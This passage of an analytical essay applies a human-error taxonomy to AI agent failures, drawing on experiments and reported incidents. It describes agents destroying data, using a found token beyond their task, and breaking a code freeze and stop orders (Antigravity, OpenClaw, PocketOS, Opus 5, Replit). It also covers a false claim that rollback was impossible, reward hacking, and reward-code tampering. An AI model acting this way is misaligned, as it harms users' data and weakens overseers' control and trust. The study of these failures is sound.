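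Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were still nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the more errors the models made, whatever their size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

The Qwen3 models did not have this problem when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well, since the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting older turns from the context helped, but it suits only tasks like this one, where only the latest total matters.

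Many of these errors pass the test for a slip. The researchers supplied the plan one word at a time, the dictionary was in the context, and the models were much more accurate at looking up numbers or adding them than at doing both. The models also followed the plan correctly for several turns, which is decent evidence that they had adopted it, even though it came from the researchers.

Errors that follow a history already containing errors are harder to classify. A model trained to continue text may follow a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum because it fits the pattern. In that case the earlier errors have changed what the model is doing, so it isn't failing to carry out the original plan. Sinha and colleagues suggest something close to this, and compare self-conditioning to the way models learn a task from examples in a prompt.

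The same group measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176.

Those were the leading models of 2025. Newer models still did worse on longer sequences in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes where one event must set off the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 working through Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with a few. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex harness. But the benchmark doesn't give models a plan, so poor planning may explain part of the drop.

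Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of agents that failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that an agent's earlier errors had misled it in a similar way in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulation of household chores). They warn that deciding whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

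### Local errors per 1,000 steps

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) counts small errors by agents checking software for security flaws. This comes closer to measuring how common slips are in ordinary work, which experiments with invented tasks can't do. Four agents each reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from an automatic scanner and decided which were real. Together they produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps.

Dar had a separate model score a sample of 11,760 steps for signs of a local error, then sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into four groups. The last column of this table gives the result of the test for a slip for each group.

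| Errors per 1,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Slip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool arguments, such as a path that doesn't exist | 8.7 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 | Sometimes |
| Repeating a call unchanged after it failed or gave an answer | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 | Sometimes, but often closer to a lapse |
| Drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty search | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 | No, a mistake |
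| Inefficient investigation, such as very general searches | 16.8 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 | No, a poor plan |

A wrong path is a slip if the agent had already seen the right one in a directory listing and typed something else. If the agent was guessing where the file might be, it carried out its guess correctly, and the wrong path is a mistake. The repeated calls are also mixed. Dar found elsewhere in the data that agents almost never retried an identical call after a failure, so most of the repeats probably followed a call that had worked. Asking again for something already received resembles a lapse, as when a person goes back to check a window they have just closed.

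The first two groups together total 11.3 errors per 1,000 steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures include errors that were not slips and leave out any slips among the 95% of sampled steps that Dar did not sort, so they are not estimates of the slip rate. Determining that rate would require reading each step alongside what the agent had seen and planned.

Dar's data contain errors that are more likely to be slips. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 303 malformed tool calls, and DeepSeek R1 wrote 245. An agent that gets the format wrong after using it correctly many times in the same run has the knowledge it needs but acts against it. Such errors usually do little damage, because the harness can't run the call and the agent can try again.

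### Google Antigravity and the D: drive

A slip does far more damage when the faulty command is valid. The best-known candidate for such a slip happened on 27 November 2025 to Tassos M, a Greek photographer who was using Antigravity, Google's programming tool, to build an app that would sort photos by rating. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, the job required a server restart, and a cache of temporary files had to be cleared first. Tassos asked Antigravity's agent to do this, and it erased his whole D: drive.

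According to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026), the agent ran the command "rmdir /s /q d:\", which on Windows deletes everything on the drive without asking for confirmation. Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) quotes the agent as saying that it had "incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive instead of the project folder. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

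Two parts of the test look easy to satisfy. Clearing the cache was a sensible plan, and an agent working on the project had presumably seen where its folder was. If the model then gave "d:\" as the path to delete, it made a terrible slip.

But the model may have written the right path. How-To Geek, in a report collected by the AI Incident Database, blamed an error in how the computer interpreted the path. That diagnosis is weak evidence because it depends on the agent's own reading of its logs. It is still plausible, because something similar has happened to users of Cursor, another AI programming tool.

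*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on Cursor's forum, quotes the agent's command, which named a single folder on the desktop. The agent had put the path inside two layers of quotation marks, and by the poster's analysis, Windows parsed them so that only "C:\" remained as the target. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, another thread on the forum, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff called the scenario familiar. It explained that two Windows command programs treat quotation marks differently, so passing a path from one to the other can shorten it to the root of the drive.

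The Cursor agent chose the right folder and named it in its command, but it used quotation marks in a way that doesn't work. This suggests that it had a wrong rule about Windows, which would make the error a mistake rather than a slip such as writing clients-b for clients-a. The agent had added a check to the end of its command to see whether the folder still existed, but the result would be the same whether the command had deleted that one folder or the entire drive.

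The Antigravity case could be either kind. Only the exact text the model produced, before any other program handled it, would show which, but the public accounts come from Tassos and the agent's apology. The best-documented slips are the small ones from experiments, where researchers know what the plan was and what the model could read.

### Instructions that stop having an effect

An agent can have a lapse either because an instruction is no longer in its context, as happened with the agent that deleted clients-b after 200 steps, or because the instruction is still there but no longer affects what the agent does.

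Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied lapses in Qwen3-8B, a small model, set to answer without reasoning first. The model worked through a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each one, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers, copy a code and point out any code that had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

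In the plain version, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps on each machine. Serval then added a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, although the model was no worse at adding the two numbers. The context was never full, and the previous count was still there in the model's last answer.

Under the three-part test, the first wrong count in each run looks like a slip, because the model had the information but its output contradicted it. "Lapse" also seems reasonable, since the model failed to carry a number from one step to the next. Human memory produces the same ambiguity. Someone who comes home to find an unposted letter on the hall table remembers at once meaning to post it, so the intention was still stored but did not come to mind at the postbox.

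Most of the later wrong counts came from continuing an earlier one. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines in the crowded version had the wrong count. In a follow-up experiment, Serval secretly raised one of the model's past counts by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting upwards from the false number. It was carrying out its plan properly on bad information, so a single slip or lapse had turned into a long series of mistakes.

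When Serval reminded the model of the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The same kind of reminder also protected the model against irrelevant text. Without it, 15 of 20 runs lost count, and with it, none of 20 did. But the reminder supplied the exact number, so the model did not have to remember it.

Other additions meant to help the model caused errors. A list of the codes that had already appeared made it somewhat better at spotting repeats, but also made it lose count in every run. When Serval repeated the full rules before each record, the model made an error about repeated codes within 25 steps in every run. These results come from one small model without reasoning, and larger models may cope better, but they suggest that repeating an instruction does not ensure that a model will follow it.

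Web agents show a similar weakness in more realistic work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a 2025 study in which agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context. The agents usually failed because they lost track of their original objective and got stuck repeating themselves. The review also cites a study of programming agents that repeated failed tool calls and reread files they had already processed.

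### The OpenClaw inbox

The most widely reported lapse affected Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to tidy her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

The agent began deleting emails without asking Yue. One of its commands, labelled "Nuclear option" in a comment, was meant to remove everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but the deletions continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

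Yue blamed compaction, a process in which the software condenses the older part of a long session to make room for more. She had used the same instructions on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

Yue's explanation is plausible, and it would make the first deletions a lapse. The agent mentioned a list of emails to keep, which suggests that it had retained part of the original task but lost the order to wait. But Yue was not certain. When another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but "Maybe I missed something", and that she hadn't yet worked that part out. If such an instruction had remained, the agent might have been choosing between two conflicting orders.

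Compaction also can't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue sent messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held the messages back until the agent finished what it was doing, so the model didn't receive them in time. If they did reach the model's context in time, the agent carried on despite the order, and "lapse" would be the wrong word. A log of the model's input at each step would show which happened.

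Windows Central reports that the agent later agreed it had violated Yue's instruction, apologised and recorded a new rule to get approval before acting. The apology doesn't show that the agent knowingly broke the instruction. Yue had already told it what it had done wrong, so it could have written the same words whether it had ignored the instruction or lost it. The new rule can prevent another lapse only if the harness puts it back into the context after each compaction.

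### Whether different causes make different errors

Some writers think comparisons like these are misleading. People slip and forget because they get tired, distracted or bored. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos rotate their dealers for this reason, but a model doesn't tire of repetitive work. Language models have a component called attention, which controls how much each earlier token influences the next one, but it has little in common with the attention that wanders during a dull drive.

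*Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) develops the objection for programming. Human programmers make errors because of biases, fatigue and limited working memory, while a model makes them because it produces statistically likely code without understanding why the code works. The resulting errors can be "superficially similar". For example, a programmer may break a project's conventions after failing to recall them, and a model may break them because they lie outside its context window. Chacón Sartori argues that because such errors have different origins, we should check for them differently and trust the code to different degrees.

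The best reply is that Reason's scheme distinguishes slips, lapses and mistakes by whether the failure came in planning, storage or execution, not by what caused it. A person might forget to post a letter because of tiredness, an interruption or a brain injury, and in each case it is a lapse. If such different causes can produce the same type of error in people, a full context window can produce it in an agent.

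Chacón Sartori's own approach allows this reply. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system's abilities depend on how it organises information, not on what the system is made of. He also accepts that people and models both have trouble keeping a large project in view. Anyone who compares the abilities of people and models on this basis can also compare their failures.

The objection still matters when we predict what will happen after a slip. When a person slips, we can guess that they were preoccupied, that they will probably notice and that a rest might help. We can't infer any of this about a model. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested became less accurate over a long task, which looks like fatigue. But they recovered when the researchers deleted the older turns, whereas hiding a tired person's earlier work would not refresh them. Mehserle realised what he had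 done almost immediately, while the model in Serval's experiment kept counting from a false number for as long as nobody corrected it.

Some of the differences are also advantages for the machine. Schneier and Sanders note that we can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which few people would put up with. They also concede that models, like people, tend to recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and that the answers of both can depend heavily on how a survey question is worded.

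The structural reply doesn't cover capture errors, because a capture error is defined by its cause, a stronger habit. An agent that writes clients-b when its plan specifies clients-a has slipped, whatever the reason. An investigator would need more evidence to show that the slip was a capture error, such as hundreds of earlier commands that named clients-b, or a test in which the error disappears when the two folder names are equally familiar.

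## Mistakes and violations: wrong beliefs, wrong rules and knowing breaches

The optimisation argument holds that nothing a trained model does is accidental, because training selected its tendencies for a reason. A good test of this argument is an error in which the agent does exactly what it planned. When an agent decides to delete something and then deletes it, no unlucky random sample or hardware fault comes between the decision and the result. The agent's trained habits of judgement strongly influence the outcome.

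The argument conflates two senses of "reason". Many hours of practice were the reason Mehserle had a strong habit of drawing his gun, but they were not his reason for acting on the night he shot Grant, when he was trying to use his taser. Similarly, training might explain why an agent deletes things rashly without showing that it meant to destroy anything its user needed. We still have to ask whether it had a false belief, followed a bad rule or knowingly broke a good one.

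### Rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes

Reason divided mistakes into two kinds, building on work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. One kind, the rule-based mistake, occurs when people apply a ready-made rule ("if this is the situation, do that") to a situation they think is familiar. The rule may be bad, or it may be good but not fit the case. The doctor who takes meningitis for flu during an epidemic is using a good rule, since it gives the right answer for nearly every feverish child that month.

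People make knowledge-based mistakes when they have no ready-made rule and must reason from their understanding of how things work. This reasoning is slow, and their understanding is often incomplete or wrong.

Agents can make both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. Suppose an agent that cleans disks follows the rule that a folder nobody has opened for a year is safe to delete. The rule works for most folders, but an auditors' folder may sit unopened until the next audit. The Cursor agent that erased a C: drive by nesting its quotation marks seems to have had a bad rule about Windows. An agent makes a knowledge-based mistake if it is using an unfamiliar hosting service and wrongly concludes that the test and live systems must have separate storage because they have separate names.

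### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS case, from April 2026, looks like a knowledge-based mistake. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

1. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
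2. It found a mismatch in some login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

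The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that the company later recovered all the data.

Crane and Abdelwahab both print the request, so there is little doubt about what the agent did. But the request doesn't name an environment, so it doesn't show whether the agent thought the volume belonged to the test system or the live one. The evidence for that is the agent's answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I guessed instead of verifying".

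A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what it believed at the time. This one fits the other facts, because the agent had been working in staging and its task gave it no reason to destroy live data. Abdelwahab also thinks the agent misjudged its task and poorly understood how much damage it could do. Railway has an interest in saying so, since its system accepted the request without asking for confirmation.

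The agent could have checked its assumption by reading Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, by looking up which environments used the volume, or by asking Crane. The token's power was harder to discover. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. The token's hidden power only partly excuses the agent, because the agent deleted a volume on purpose.

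Crane thinks the agent also broke its rules, and the agent agreed. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule's wording doesn't cover it, though whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover a deleted database. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that every rule has this weakness, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They compare it to the "flying wedge" in early American football, in which a whole team linked arms and charged down the field. The tactic was legal until the sport's authorities saw what it did to the game and changed the rules.

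The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess. An agent can knowingly break that instruction only if it notices that it is guessing, and an agent that is sure of a false belief does not notice. The evidence therefore fits a mistake better than a violation. A record of the agent's reasoning before the request could change that conclusion, for example if the agent had written that the volume might be live and that it would take the risk.

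### Whether acting without checking is an error in itself

Suppose that an agent's belief has a probability p of being false, that acting on it would then cause a loss L, and that a check costing c would reveal the truth. The check is worth making when:

p × L > c

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a volume holds only test data, and that deleting live data would lose its users 500 hours of work. Deleting the volume without checking would lose them 0.01 × 500 = 5 hours on average, while looking it up takes a minute. The agent should look it up, even though it is very probably right. It could reasonably skip the check only if its chance of being wrong were below 1 in 30,000.

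By this standard, acting without checking is a planning error even if no harm follows. An agent that guesses correctly and deletes a volume of test data has made the same error as one that guesses wrongly, because both plans left out a check worth making. This error is also separate from the false belief, since a careful agent may believe something false, check it and do no damage.

A failure to check can be a lapse or a violation instead of a mistake. The agent had a lapse if it planned to look up the volume but the step dropped out of its context. It committed a violation if it knew of an instruction to look up every volume and decided not to follow it.

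The formula also depends on how well the agent judges its own uncertainty. An agent that wrongly puts its chance of error at one in a million will skip the check. That decision is correct given the estimate, so the error is in the agent's confidence. Such overconfidence may be common, since Schneier and Sanders observe that models state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

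Three months after the PocketOS deletion, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal project. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. Antipov, who also covered the loss of the 48,218 files, gives the fullest account.

The developer was reworking some pages of a website and had connected the agent directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Prisma keeps a folder of migrations, files that each record one change to that structure. To plan a new change, older versions of Prisma empty a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, and replay the migrations in it to work out what structure the real database should have.

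The agent ran "prisma migrate diff" and gave the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder. The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables weren't recreated because the old migrations didn't include them. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it was to blame for destroying the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

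According to Antipov's headline, Claude confused the live environment with a test one. That may be right, but at least two other explanations fit the command. The agent may have known that the address led to the live database but not that Prisma empties a shadow database. A command called "diff" normally compares two things without changing either, so an agent that relied on this would have made a rule-based mistake, by applying a good rule to an exception. Or the agent may have meant to give the address of a scratch database and written the wrong one, which would be a slip. Antipov quotes only the messages that the agent wrote after the damage, and they aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

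People can make the same error. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway user, azarapersi, reported losing every table after running the same command with the live database's address in the same place. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, attributes such losses to tools rather than agents, because Prisma wipes the shadow database on every run without a confirmation prompt. Madden was writing on Prisma's blog to promote a new version that needs no shadow database, but the Railway user's loss supports his claim.

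A badly designed tool doesn't excuse the agent completely. Prisma's documentation warned that using the same address for the real database and the shadow database "might delete all the data". By the test above, the agent should have read this or compared the two addresses before running the command, because it was working on a live database and the check would have taken seconds. It doesn't seem to have broken any rule, since the developer had allowed it to run commands without approval.

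### The Replit freeze

The best-known case of an agent ignoring an instruction happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent ran database commands anyway and deleted live records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

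When Lemkin questioned it, the agent agreed that it had violated his instructions and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Fortune (2025) reports that it blamed its panic on empty query results. Gizmodo reports that it had seen what looked like an empty database.

The agent's answer to Lemkin repeated the wording of the order, which his question had not contained, so the text must have been available to the agent by then. It might not have been available at the time of the deletion. Lemkin had been working with the agent for days, so the order could have dropped out of its context, and the software might have loaded it again only after the deletion.

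The agent may have misread the instruction. It may have taken the freeze to cover the app's code but not its data, or thought that a command run on an empty database would change nothing, though "No more changes" is about as clear as an instruction can be. Badea and Artus's argument makes it easy to suggest a misreading, but it applies to every rule, so it could be used to excuse any breach.

The agent may have overridden the freeze. On this explanation, it saw the empty results, knew that the freeze applied, and put an urgent repair ahead of it, which would be a violation. This fits what the agent said about panicking, but it said that only after Lemkin had accused it of acting without permission.

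A misreading or an override seems more likely than forgetting, but the public evidence can't establish which it was. According to The Stack, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) says Lemkin reported another breach of a freeze on 20 July, seconds after he had complained that nobody could enforce one. A second breach so soon makes a one-off slip less likely.

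Even if the agent did override the order, it may not have meant to destroy the records. If it believed that the database was already empty, it committed a violation by knowingly breaking the freeze, but losing the data was a mistake. The British shunters who stood between moving wagons also broke a rule on purpose without intending what followed.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but a rollback worked. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made this up or not known about the rollback option. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. If that is why it gave the wrong answer, this too was a mistake, although some headlines called it a lie.

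### How DeepMind separates mistakes from misalignment

Whether an agent knew what it was doing is also central to how Google DeepMind classifies the risks of advanced AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, count a system as misaligned if it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". In a mistake, a short series of outputs directly causes harm that the developer didn't want, but the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences". In their example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut.

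They draw the line there because the two problems need different remedies. A mistaken system isn't working against anyone, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work as well on its errors as on human ones. They list four ways to reduce mistakes: improving the AI's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking the safety of its actions automatically, and releasing it in stages. Greater capability should help because a mistake, by their definition, involves not knowing what an action will lead to, and a more capable system can foresee more. Capability doesn't help in the same way with misalignment. Shah and colleagues count it among the factors that could produce a system that deliberately deceives people, because such a system has to be able to plan.

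The PocketOS and Opus 5 cases suggest a limit to this. Crane stressed that he was using the most capable and expensive model available, and the developer whose database Opus 5 wiped complained that weaker models had never done so. Two anecdotes can't show that capable models make more mistakes, but people give capable agents more to do. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake on one in 1,000 risky actions and takes 1,000 of them a year. If its successor makes one on only one in 10,000 but people trust it with 50,000 a year, harmful mistakes rise from one a year to five.

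Shah and colleagues also use "know" very broadly in their definitions. In their more precise version, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. A reason counts if researchers could detect it from the model's internal activity, even if the system can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

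This means many wrong beliefs no longer count as mistakes. In one of their scenarios, developers train an AI system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it when they catch it trading on inside information. Training might then select a system that "honestly believes" its fraud is legitimate. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, although a person with the same sincere belief would be making a mistake in Reason's sense.

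| Case | By the agent's plan and beliefs | By Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has told the agent that a power line needs maintenance | Mistake | Mistake |
| The agent learned a wrong rule about quotation marks in training | Mistake | Misalignment, taken literally |
| The trading system sincerely believes that its fraud is legitimate | Mistake | Misalignment |
| The agent deletes a folder that it knows it should keep | Violation | Misalignment |

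The second row fits the definition awkwardly, because the wrong rule is inside the model and its developers would not endorse it, yet few people would call an agent misaligned for misunderstanding Windows. Shah and colleagues might reply that nothing in the model represented the lost files, so it did not know about the harm in any sense. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the test to whether the system could foresee the harm, rather than where the reason for the harm lies. They do warn that their categories can overlap.

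### Reward hacking

The optimisation argument is strongest where training has rewarded the unwanted behaviour itself. In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming and say it is very common.

Suppose developers train an agent to clean disks and score it by how much space it frees. A careful run frees 40 gigabytes. A run that also deletes the auditors' folder frees 55 and scores higher, so training makes such deletions more likely.

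The developers made a mistake. They carried out their plan as intended, but it was based on the false belief that freeing more space meant cleaning a disk better. They are like the programmer who types a plus sign where the program should multiply, except that they never wrote an instruction to delete the folder.

Whether the agent has also erred depends on what it understands. If it has learned only that deleting more is better, it has no false belief about the disk and its action matches its plan, so its output is an error only by the standard of the developers or the user. But if it understands that the user wants the folder kept and deletes it for the score, it commits a violation, even though the developers also made a mistake.

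Language models can often represent what people want, so this second possibility is real. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated view 80% of the time. They suggest that human raters had rewarded agreement during training. In another experiment, models that had learned minor tricks such as flattery occasionally tampered with the code that calculated their reward. That is hard to describe as a misunderstanding of the task, although a model could alter its reward code without considering what its developers would think.

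### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that matches the intended one only in training, even when the scoring is correct. In a standard example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, because reaching the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training.

The disk-cleaning agent could go wrong in this way too. Suppose the developers fix the scoring, then train the agent on 10,000 disks where every folder that nobody has opened for a year happens to be useless. "Delete what the user doesn't need" and "delete whatever nobody has opened for a year" then get the same score on every training disk. But only the second rule would delete an auditors' folder that the user still needs and nobody has opened for 14 months.

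The deletion might be a rule-based mistake or the pursuit of a wrong aim. We can test which by telling the agent that the auditors need the folder. If it was using age as a sign that the user didn't need a folder, it should now keep this one. If it understands the message and still deletes the folder, then deleting old folders has become an aim in itself, and the fault is in that aim rather than in the agent's choice of how to reach it.

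The developers bear most of the responsibility for the wrong aim, since they chose training disks that did not distinguish between the two aims. They made a mistake if they assumed the disks were representative and could have found out that they weren't. But no finite set of training disks covers every situation, so there may be failures of this kind that no reasonable developer would have foreseen.

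### How far the optimisation argument reaches

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size rather than their colour.

In reward hacking, training selects for the unwanted behaviour, because deleting the auditors' folder earned the extra points. The optimisation argument is largely right here. An agent that deletes such folders after this training has not had an accident or made a slip, and we should expect it to do the same again. But the developers did not intend the result, and we can't conclude from the argument that the agent meant to harm anyone.

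In goal misgeneralisation, the unwanted aim is like the colour of the balls. Training favoured agents that cleared the 10,000 disks correctly, and an agent that deleted by age did this as well as one that deleted by need, so the rewards can't explain why the agent ended up with one aim and not the other. Shah and colleagues attribute such outcomes to inductive biases, a learning system's built-in tendencies to settle on one pattern when several fit the data equally well. The argument's third premise, that whatever selection produces is there for a reason, is false of such traits unless "for a reason" means only that they have a cause, which is also true of accidents.

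The argument applies least to false beliefs that an agent forms while working. Training may have rewarded Claude for finishing tasks without stopping to ask, and if so, its readiness to guess in the PocketOS case was no accident. But training can't have selected Claude's belief about a storage volume it first encountered that afternoon.

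## Whether a model can tell what it meant to do

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for his current term and his class notes from 2023. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) prints the message in translation. Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not made the edits, according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026).

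Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) points out that Baude had not yet noticed the loss. Claude also suggested restoring the files from Dropbox, which worked. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* quotes a further message: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness".

Claude therefore described one deletion both as an accident and as carelessness. It could be both if "accidentally" means only that Claude did not want the files gone. It could not be both in the narrow sense, because carelessness is a fault in the agent's own decision. Neither message shows whether the error was a mistake or a slip, since Claude could have apologised in the same words for either. It would be a mistake if Claude wrote a clean-up command that matched more files than it expected, and a slip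 if it typed the wrong folder name.

A model that has deleted someone's work might call itself careless because it has read the record of its commands, in which case it has no more information than anyone else who reads that record. It might also do so because it learned to write from human text, and people who delete someone else's work usually apologise that way. Its account is better evidence than an outsider's only if it can draw on something an outsider lacks, such as its internal states from around the time of the deletion.

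### A word that the model did not choose

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The basic procedure was simple:

1. The model read a sentence, and the prompt asked for the word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". Text that someone else places in a model's reply is called a prefill.
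3. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

The models usually answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say "bread". They could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and judging that the word was an unlikely response, or by comparing it with what they had been about to say.

To find out which, Lindsey changed the models' internal activity without changing the text. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. The resulting pattern roughly represents bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while it was processing the sentence, before the inserted word.

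The model then said more often that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example it gave a plausible reason and stood by it, but in the bread example its reason was so odd that the model backed away from it.

Lindsey ran 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply called the word unintended. The share of such replies is the apology rate. Several controls narrow down what changed it:

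| What Lindsey did | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Injected nothing | How often the model apologises by default |
| Injected a different random word before the prefill | Whether any disturbance reduces apologies |
| Injected the matching word after the prefill, during the question | Whether having the word active at the time of answering is enough |
| Asked the model to copy out the sentence | Whether the injection had overwritten what the model read |

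In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching word before the prefill significantly reduced apologies, but only when done in a range of layers (successive stages of the model's processing) centred slightly past the halfway point. Injecting it after the prefill had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on what had been active before the word appeared, which rereading the text alone can't explain.

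Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. For this comparison, Lindsey used each model's biggest drop across all layers and injection strengths, which probably exaggerates the effect. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the biggest drop among many settings will be partly due to luck. The null result makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect.

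The experiment also gives a reason to distrust such answers. With the pattern in place, Opus 4.1 described a word that Lindsey had chosen as its own choice, and its explanation for choosing the word can't have been true. Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails. In a separate test, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best settings.

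If agents do have a check of this kind, which compares an output with what the model was about to produce, it could help with slips. When an agent plans to delete clients-a but an unlucky draw makes it write clients-b, the command conflicts with its earlier state, and the agent might correctly say that it did not mean to write that. But an agent that deletes clients-b because it trusts an out-of-date note has written what it was about to write, and it should say that it meant to if asked. Comparing the command with the plan will not reveal its error, which was a false belief about the auditors.

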